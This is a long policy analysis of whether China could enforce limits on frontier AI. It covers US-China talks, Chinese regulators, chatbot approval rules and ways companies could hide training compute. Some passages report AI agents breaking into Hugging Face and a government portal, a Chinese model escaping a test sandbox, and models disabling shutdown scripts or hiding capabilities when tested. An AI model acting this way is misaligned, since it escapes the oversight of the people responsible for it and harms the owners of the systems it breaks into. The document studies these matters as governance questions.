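# Whether China could enforce limits on its own frontier AI development

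## What China would have to enforce and how its government carries out orders

China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, and their governments have talked on and off since 2024 about the technology's risks. They have not agreed to any limits on how either country develops it. If China's leaders did accept limits, it isn't obvious that they could enforce them. The limits might be safety requirements for the most capable models, a cap on the computing power used to train them, or a complete halt to development. In each case, the leaders would have to make private companies, provincial governments, university scientists and the armed forces comply.

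Whether China could enforce limits on frontier AI development is a question of what political scientists call state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its willingness to make them. In China, the government is the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the state bodies it directs.

Events in 2026 made the question more practical. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that pursue a task without step-by-step instructions) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The US broadcaster VOA reported that an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military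 SI*. An American pause would raise the question of whether Chinese laboratories would stop too, and the value of a Chinese promise to stop would depend on Beijing's ability to enforce it.

### The talks so far

The first intergovernmental meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. That November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a statement about who may launch a missile, which leaves alone what laboratories may build. The Geneva channel then died with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two governments' AI bureaucracies, puts this down mainly to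 staffing: generalists ran the channel, and neither country had an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached.)

Talks resumed under Donald Trump. After his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing.

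In September, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired a first round of the dialogue in the United States, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue begins") reported. Xi made a state visit to Washington within days. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese account, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced much the same, using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". But Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would call for the channel or what notice each side would owe the other.

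Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The following day, American officials made claims that went beyond the written statements. Bessent described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks mentions it. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

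UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, it was unconfirmed whether that round had taken place. The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

Nothing on that list requires a laboratory in either country to train a smaller model, delay a release or drop a project. Recent discussion has moved closer to limits on development, though. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*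 (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"), that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Anything further looks unlikely. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Four possible commitments

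Most of what Beijing might promise falls under four commitments, which would require the state to do very different things. They are listed here in rough order of difficulty.

| Commitment | Who must report | What the state must measure | Who must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Any developer whose system escapes control or does serious harm | How serious the incident was | Nobody |
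| Pre-release testing | Developers of frontier models, before each release | What dangerous things the model can do | A developer whose model fails |
| Training-compute limit | Developers and data-centre operators | Arithmetic operations in each training run | Anyone whose run would pass the ceiling |
| Development pause | Every laboratory capable of frontier work, state and military ones included | Whether work on stronger models continues anywhere | All of them |

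Notification is the easiest commitment to meet, because a company only has to report what happened, but it requires domestic rules before it can work between countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably some technical staff. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, writes in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that the governments have to settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if one side fails to. The same questions arise between Beijing and Chinese companies. An engineer who discovers that an AI agent has gotten into someone else's server has good reasons to fix the problem without reporting it, and if she does, the government won't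 know it happened.

Pre-release testing would require a company to wait for approval as well as provide information. The state needs testers who understand the models, access to the models, a standard for failure, and an official who can refuse a release and withstand the complaints. China has some of these. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, algorithms and public AI services, already makes developers of large language models undergo security assessments. But its authority grew out of control over information and public opinion, and according to the Asia Society analysis, Beijing still has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of frontier models. Testing an open-weight model after release is too late, because the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Pre-release testing also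 does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

A training-compute limit shifts attention from the finished model to the machines that make it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. An inspector can estimate it from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

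Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations if they run at 40% of that peak for 100 days. Another rule of thumb estimates the total from the model, at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector with honest figures for both the chips and the model can check one estimate against the other.

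The ceiling is hard to check because the developer knows all the figures, while an outsider might know only the number of chips and the electricity bill. A company can hide the size of a run by splitting it between sites or recording part of it as ordinary customer work. As engineers find more efficient methods, the same number of operations also produces a stronger model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the ceiling over the objections of companies just below it.

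To enforce a pause, China would first have to define what it forbids, including whether it covers further training of existing models or papers on better algorithms. Data centres would presumably keep answering customers' queries, so high power use would not show whether a company was complying. The pause would also have to bind every developer, including laboratories that serve the armed forces, which answer to the Central Military Commission, a party body outside the civilian government. A company that secretly kept working while all its rivals stopped could come to dominate the field, a larger gain than it would get from exceeding a compute ceiling. Companies know this, so each has a reason to doubt that the others are complying.

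The ranking is approximate. Counting chips is more routine than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a state with plenty of inspectors and few AI evaluators might find a compute limit easier to enforce than a serious testing regime. The burden on companies, and with it their reason to evade, rises fairly reliably from the first commitment to the last.

### Commanding and carrying out

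People who call the Chinese state strong often conflate two kinds of power that the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished in a 1984 essay, *The Autonomous Power of the State*. Despotic power is the range of things that rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A ruler can have a lot of one and little of the other. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he pleased with any subject, but he had few officials and slow roads. A modern democracy has to negotiate over almost everything, but it knows what most of its residents earn and can deduct tax before they are paid.

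Enforcing an AI limit would take both despotic and infrastructural power. The Chinese leadership has plenty of despotic power, which would let it summon the head of a technology company and order him to cancel a release. It would need infrastructural power to find out how many chips are in a warehouse in a distant province and what they were used for on a given day.

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, is the classic account of why the second kind is hard in China. It follows decisions about large energy projects, including the Three Gorges dam. Ministries and provinces in China hold similar rank, and bodies of the same rank can't give each other binding orders. Organisations with their own interests to protect therefore bargain over a central policy, which may be delayed or weakened as a result. Scholars of Chinese politics call this model "fragmented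 authoritarianism". The feature that matters for enforcement is fragmented authority, the division of power among bodies that must bargain before a central policy takes effect.

AI policy fits the description. Besides the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, has a growing role in computing infrastructure. Asia Society calls the arrangement "fragmented by design", with agencies checking one another's authority. It thinks the fragmentation has increased since the 2022 party congress because Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios instead of putting AI under one chain of command. It also describes a small precedent in the National Data Administration, which was set up under the NDRC in 2023 to open up the data that large technology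 firms keep to themselves. Early efforts to inventory that data reportedly met resistance. An inventory of training runs would require the same firms to disclose information at least as sensitive.

At lower levels of government, the bargaining is less open. If the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered every data centre in China to register its AI chips within 60 days, MIIT would write a detailed notice and send it to the provincial industry departments. Each province would add a work plan and pass the order to its cities, which would pass it to their counties, where an industry bureau with a dozen staff would have to carry it out. The bureau takes professional guidance from the industry departments above it, but the county's leaders control its budget and its director's next job. If those leaders had spent three years attracting the county's only data centre, the director might phone its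 manager and report whatever number he gave. Nobody would have disobeyed the order, and Beijing would receive a complete table on time, but some of the numbers in it would be wrong.

Beijing relies on cadre evaluation to get officials to carry out its orders. Superiors score officials against targets, and promotion and punishment depend on the scores. In 2003 work on the management of township officials, Maria Edin described a top class of targets that carry a veto. An official who misses one forfeits the credit for everything else. Writing on rural China in 1999, Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li described how such scoring led local officials to enforce policies that their superiors could measure, including ones that villagers hated, and neglect those that were harder to measure.

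In the imaginary county, the director counts the data centre's racks himself only if the county party secretary's promotion depends on the figure and someone higher up can check it. Without an independent check, heavy penalties mostly lead officials to make their reported figures look better. Chips and megawatts make better targets than judgement does, which is a reason to think that a compute limit, though difficult, suits the Chinese system better than a duty to judge whether a model is dangerous.

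When scoring works too slowly, the leadership can turn to campaign enforcement, a short, intense drive in which a political order with quotas and punishments replaces ordinary procedure. Inspectors come from outside the county, so the director's friendship with the manager no longer protects either of them. Campaigns are fast but crude. An official under a quota has more to fear from closing too little than from closing too much, so the county may switch off the hospital's servers along with the data centre. The inspectors also eventually leave, but a development pause would need enforcement this intense for as long as it lasted.

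### Stopping at will, or dissolving on the way down

This leads to two opposite expectations. The first is that a one-party state can stop its laboratories whenever it likes, an old idea in the study of communist government. *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), by Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, portrayed regimes in which a single party controls the police, the press and the whole economy. The leader of such a regime could shut a laboratory simply by ordering it. That account has no place for large private technology firms, but parts of China's AI sector still resemble it. The CAC's registration system is the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services, and Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC. Asia Society expects warnings about AI that pass through this channel to reach the top leadership quickly.

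The second expectation is that orders from Beijing lose force as they pass down through the government. According to a Chinese saying, those above have their policies and those below have their countermeasures. Lieberthal and Oksenberg developed the idea in their scholarship, although they documented delay and dilution more than defiance. The Asia Society analysis applies it to AI, arguing that "even moments of political will may fail to generate operational cooperation" when nobody is responsible for the problem. But that claim is about diplomacy, and the analysis makes the same diagnosis of Washington. An agency that can't negotiate a testing standard with foreigners might still be able to close a laboratory in Beijing.

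The two camps seem to have different orders in mind. The first seems to mean telling a handful of well-known companies, which the leadership can contact directly, to hold back a release. The second seems to mean getting honest chip counts from thousands of counties year after year, which is an ongoing administrative task. Much of the disagreement is about which of these an AI limit would resemble. If frontier training needs a few enormous sites that belong to famous firms, the first camp's expectation looks better. If developers can spread the work across many smaller sites, or get equally strong models from less computing, the second camp's expectation becomes more plausible.

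### Wanting limits and being able to impose them

Xi's calls for AI safeguards are evidence of what Beijing wants, but they don't show whether it can enforce them. He urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen he called on China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", as paraphrased in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

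China could support AI safeguards without slowing development. Days after the September summit, it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China has a clear motive to continue. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argued in remarks reported by VOA that China trails the United States but remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

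The Chinese government's willingness to limit frontier AI development is distinct from its ability to enforce a limit, though the two interact. Leaders who expect widespread cheating at home have less reason to promise other countries restraint, because the promise would reduce growth and embarrass them diplomatically while adding little safety. An assessment of China's ability has to rest more on what the state has managed to enforce than on what its leaders say about AI.

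When a county ignores a central rule, outsiders can't tell from the failure alone whether Beijing couldn't make it obey or didn't much mind. Failures are more informative when the leadership visibly tried hard to get compliance, by dismissing officials, accepting lost output or sending inspectors back a second time, and still didn't get it. A ban that held against companies with a great deal to lose and somewhere in China to hide is better evidence about frontier AI than one that held because its targets were easy to find or their owners could move abroad.

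## Who in Beijing would set the limit and judge compliance

Nobody in Beijing clearly has the job of writing a limit on frontier AI development. Suppose Xi promised Washington that no Chinese company would train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would have to run for about 290 days to reach that limit, so it would affect only very large training runs.

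On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs export controls, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft restrictions on exporting AI technology. According to Alex Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the restrictions cover a model as a frontier model if it meets any of three criteria: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the top ten of a Chinese or foreign leaderboard. The draft covers only exports, so a company could still train a model of any size in China. But to write it, the two ministries had to agree on what a frontier model is, and a domestic limit would first need such a definition too.

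### An order on its way through the ministries

An order this costly to industry would probably have to come from above the ministries, from one of at least two party commissions that could claim authority over it. Cai Qi sits on the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the CAC and would probably treat a compute ceiling as a security measure. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, works through the Central Science and Technology Commission, which according to Asia Society helps coordinate the big state-backed programmes in AI and semiconductors. If that commission issued the order, it would be restricting an industry it exists to build up.

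MIIT is the obvious candidate to define the threshold because it writes technical standards, and the NDRC would want a say because it plans the computing infrastructure. Yet the October draft came from MOFCOM, which gave a safety rationale for it. A spokesperson said the controls would help ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. MOFCOM had also consulted the industry. A 9 July policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described reported meetings between the ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The draft followed quickly, about three months later. A limit on domestic training would hurt the same companies much more, and more ministries would have reason to object.

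A compute limit requires people who can test models as well as people who can count chips. As training methods improve, regulators can't decide how far to lower the limit unless they know what the models just below it can do. Beijing still lacks a frontier-risk evaluator to do that testing.

The CAC can keep an AI service from the public by withholding registration, but that power doesn't cover training runs, which aren't public services. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, supervises the security of company networks, and the Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence threats. Either ministry could presumably get into a data centre if the leadership told it to, but neither has an evident mandate to halt a training run because it is too big.

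MIIT and the CAC could also disagree about whether a company has complied. Suppose a company counts only the final stage of training and reports 8 × 10^25 operations. MIIT accepts the figure, but the CAC thinks that earlier, discarded runs should count too, which would put the company over the ceiling. Neither body can give the other orders, and they answer to different politicians, MIIT to Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing and the CAC to Cai. The case would have to go up to the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who run the country, or to Xi. That works for one big case but would work badly for dozens of small ones a year, and officials who know this may prefer not to pursue the small ones.

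| Step | Body best placed to act | Clear owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the limit | A party commission, for cyberspace or for science and technology | No, though Xi could pick one |
| Define the threshold | MIIT, or MOFCOM and the science ministry as in the export draft | No |
| Test models near the ceiling | State-backed laboratories | No |
| Keep a service from the public | CAC | Yes |
| Halt a training run | CAC, MIIT or the police, on a special order | No |
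| Settle a dispute between ministries | Vice premiers, then the Standing Committee | Yes, but it has little time |

Military laboratories fall outside the table, since they answer to the Central Military Commission.

### Those who can test and those who can forbid

China's regulators lack the specialised skill to evaluate AI models, and the people who know most about evaluating them lack the power to regulate. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't block a release either, and it tests the leading companies' models under voluntary agreements. But China's testers don't appear to work inside the country's AI companies to the extent that CAISI's do, and they seem to lack the links with police and biosecurity experts that they would need to test a model under classified conditions.

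MOFCOM's export draft would ban the export of AI systems that are good at escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) or at copying themselves. Trade officials can't identify those abilities from a specification sheet, so someone has to run the model and test for them. The leaderboard criterion looks like a way around this difficulty, because it lets officials use someone else's assessment. Colville suggests that the ministries might rely on sites such as Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, which rank models for customers. That could work for exports, but it wouldn't detect a powerful model that a company had trained in secret.

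China has people who can run such tests, but the organisation that sounds most like a testing agency, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), isn't one. It appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, and its members present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found from dozens of interviews that it is a network of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China abroad, and that it does not test models itself. Its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. The researchers think the loose structure suits the government, which doesn't have to choose a winner among rival institutes. This is a drawback for enforcement, since a regulator would need one institute whose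 verdict counted.

Singer and colleagues name three members that do test models: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT; the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for outputs ranging from text that damages China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of their work is sometimes unclear.

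The Shanghai laboratory has published the most about extreme risks. In July 2025 it issued a risk-management framework jointly with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy. It also issued a technical report that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested a range of Chinese and foreign models for dangers that included help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. The researchers set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers couldn't rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. A serious limit would need this kind of testing. But the laboratory set the lines itself, and a company whose model crosses one has no legal duty to respond.

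The government's newer effort is a national safety benchmark. A research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build it in July 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. A model could do well on all six and still be very good at breaking into computers. Some of the 31 risks may concern dangerous abilities, but the reported emphasis is on false answers, leaked data and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety rules.

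In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a sandbox during testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *Explained*. Chinese testers may have seen something similar and said nothing, but they had no power to make Moonshot fix it.

China has capable testers, though probably too few of them. The main gap is the lack of an official who must base decisions on their results. The leadership could assign that duty by order.

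### How long such gaps have taken to close

The CAC is the product of an order like that. In the early 2010s many agencies shared control of the Chinese internet. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance came in June 2013. By February 2014 Xi was chairing a new party leading group on cybersecurity, and that August the State Council gave the CAC authority over online content across the country. The CAC gained expertise later, in March 2018, when a party reorganisation plan moved the national centre behind CNCERT, China's emergency-response team for computer networks, from MIIT to the CAC.

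The transfer has mattered for AI because CNCERT and a national standards committee wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. Asia Society calls the second version, from September 2025, the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. It grades risks and covers both misuse in weapons and loss of control. The CAC could presumably take over an AI laboratory as it took over CNCERT, so it would not have to train testers first.

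A crisis can take longer than a leader's order to bring regulators together. In September 2008, China learned that dairy companies had sold milk powder containing melamine, an industrial chemical that made about 300,000 infants ill. Several agencies had each overseen one part of the food chain, and each could blame the next. The legislature passed a food safety law within six months, but the law left most of that division in place. The government set up a high-level commission in 2010 but didn't put most food safety oversight under a single ministry-level agency until March 2013.

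In both cases Beijing put someone senior in charge long before it settled who would do the technical work, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. It doesn't seem to have put anyone senior in charge of AI yet, and there was no sign of a new central AI regulator by early December 2026. Instead, the agencies have kept working jointly. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in a May policy on AI agents, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect and block bad behaviour, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The market regulator is also involved, and announced in November that China was drafting an international standard on generative-AI risks with other countries, Xinhua reported.

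Some officials evidently want more than this. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, which suggests he does not think one exists yet. According to NDTV, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. Such a law could name a regulator.

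The new bodies China has created are meant to promote the industry. The National Data Group, a state company that opened in October, will develop and sell access to data, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* describes an AI bureau that a district of Guangzhou opened in December 2025 to end "fragmented management" of the sector. The bureau's main work is attracting AI companies. Chinese officials can apparently recognize and fix the problems caused by scattered authority when their aim is growth.

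### A regulator that depends on the party

Even a single AI regulator in China might not judge compliance honestly. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. In China, other ministries can also capture a regulator. The State Electricity Regulatory Commission began work in 2003 to oversee the power companies, but the NDRC kept control of electricity prices, the regulatory tool that mattered most to those companies. In 2013 the government abolished the commission and moved its work to an energy agency under the NDRC.

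China's AI testers are open to both kinds of pressure. MIIT is responsible for making Chinese industry grow, and it oversees both CAICT and the centre that is building the safety benchmark. On 4 November 2026 CAICT launched a voluntary pact on AI agents with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations, 20 in all, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) ("Huawei, Tencent and others issue self-discipline pact on AI agents"). The members promise risk assessments, monitoring and a cut-off for agents that behave abnormally. The pact may well do some good, but it also makes CAICT a partner of companies whose models it might one day have to fail. The benchmark has a similar flaw, because its builders invited companies to help design it. It made sense to invite them, since they know a lot about how their models go wrong, but each company has an interest in a test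 that its own models pass.

A counterargument is that independence would make a Chinese regulator weaker. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration of China, also runs the general office of the party commission above it and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. A company that defied him would be defying the party, and it could expect little help from a court or a friendly ministry. An independent agency would have to give reasons for its decisions and wait out appeals while the training run continued. American testing is not fully independent either. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society.

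Zhuang's closeness to the party would help most if the leadership already wanted something stopped, for example if Xi decided that nobody should exceed 10^26 operations. It would help less if the regulator had to bring bad news. If testers found a serious danger in the best model of a company that the leadership was holding up as proof of China's progress, Zhuang would have to report it to the people who decide whether he keeps his job, and a tester at CAICT would have to get the finding past MIIT first.

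## Control over private AI companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already decides which AI services the Chinese public may use. Companies have needed its approval since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. This approval process is the closest thing China has to pre-release testing, and it has run long enough to show what the state can make AI companies do.

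### Getting a chatbot approved

The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. The provider carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, following a technical document that TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard.

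The company starts with its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Next the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90% acceptably. Two smaller banks test its refusals. The model must decline at least 95% of the questions in the first bank, and may decline no more than 5% of those in the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. Without the second bank, a cautious company could train its model to refuse every question about China.

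The start-up sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with the question banks and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there test the model before passing the file to Beijing, and the process can take months. A company that builds on somebody else's approved model goes through a lighter registration. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total has grown since. A government-backed research centre counts 10,740 Chinese companies in large models, agents, robotics and related fields, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Most of them presumably have no model of their own to file.

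Companies wait for permission even when they have commercial reasons not to. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, when Chinese technology firms were rushing to answer ChatGPT. It had a finished product and eager customers, but didn't open Ernie to the general public until the end of August, after the first approvals.

The penalties for breaking the rules start low. In April 2026 the CAC had local authorities issue warnings and correction orders to Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, three apps belonging to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The regulator can also act against many small offenders at once, and reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

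Since January 2026 the maximum fine for serious violations of the Cybersecurity Law has been 10 million yuan, or about $1.49 million. That is not much for a large laboratory. Renting the ten thousand chips in the earlier example for 100 days, at two dollars an hour each, would cost about $48 million, 32 times the maximum fine. Suspending a service is a bigger threat, because its users can switch to a rival the same day.

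### What the filing leaves out

The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringements of people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses such as medicine. The benchmark that the centre under MIIT is building also covers 31 risks, so it may start from the same list. The 2023 measures have the same emphasis. *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025) summarises them as duties to protect personal data, ensure accuracy and respect intellectual property. A model that could break into a hospital's network might pass easily if it avoided prohibited political content.

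A bigger gap for limiting development is that the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. No company has to file a training run, however large. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, The Straits Times reported. It can train them without asking the CAC, which would get involved only when Alibaba wanted to offer one to the public.

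An AI company might never want to release its strongest model. It could use the model internally for a year to write code and design experiments, and release only a smaller model trained on its outputs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would then test only the smaller model.

The CAC could extend the procedure by requiring companies to file before they train. The provincial offices already exist, and companies are used to dealing with them. But officials can check a chatbot by asking it questions, and they have no similarly easy way to check a company's statement about how much computing it intends to use.

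### Frontier risks on paper

The government's documents have moved towards covering frontier risks faster than its approval procedure has. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) pointed out that the September 2025 version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

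A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that noticed they were being tested and hid their capabilities, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems. In the preface, the committee warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether it will develop beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. Researchers at American AI companies have been raising the same worries. TC260 also has worries of its own, and lists foreign export controls that cut off China's chip supply among the safety risks inherent in AI.

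The framework doesn't bind anyone, though Mills calls it a mandate. TC260 says the aim is to build consensus on how to handle the risks, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson described the framework as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

A framework like this can still become law in stages. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling AI risk warning: what should we do?"), a Korean commentary, describes the intended route, in which national standards incorporate the framework, industry rules incorporate the standards, and companies then apply the rules. The appendix on agents already proposes practical measures. It would give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky operations,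 and cancel the agent's credentials when the company retires it.

Most Chinese standards are only recommended, however. MIIT says China has formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (People's Daily Online, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026), but that number gives little indication of how many are mandatory for companies. The planned mandatory standard for agents has some support within the CAC. Wang Lihong, a senior official there, called in September for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, Outlook India reported. MIIT's latest proposal for a mandatory standard, announced in early December, would instead stop humanoid robots from making their users emotionally dependent on them, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.

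Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made the broadest promise at a press conference on 3 November 2026. According to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?"), he said China would speed up a comprehensive AI law, write safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, and legislate on data, computing power and algorithms. He also said developers would disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, which is close to the first of the four commitments. The Korean broadcaster SBS, in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* ("China tightens AI rules as fears of loss of control spread"), expected the rules to cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

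The mention of computing power matters most here, because a law could give regulators authority over training that the 2023 measures don't give them, though it is unclear whether it will. Wang also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies may try things out under looser rules. The State Council put the law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off in 2025. It returned in 2026, when a vice minister of justice named AI legislation as a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

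| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Must companies obey? | Does it cover training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes | No |
| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | No | Only as guidance |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Yes, once issued | Unclear |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised | Yes, once passed | Possibly |

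None of the drafts appears to put government staff inside the laboratories. Anthropic has called for independent monitors to work within AI companies, and Outlook India notes that China has not proposed this. China relies instead on duties for developers, standards and outside tests.

### Promises that companies made themselves

Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments that cover more of the development process than the law does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish the level of risk they would regard as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level, which would amount to a conditional pause for any company that kept the promise.

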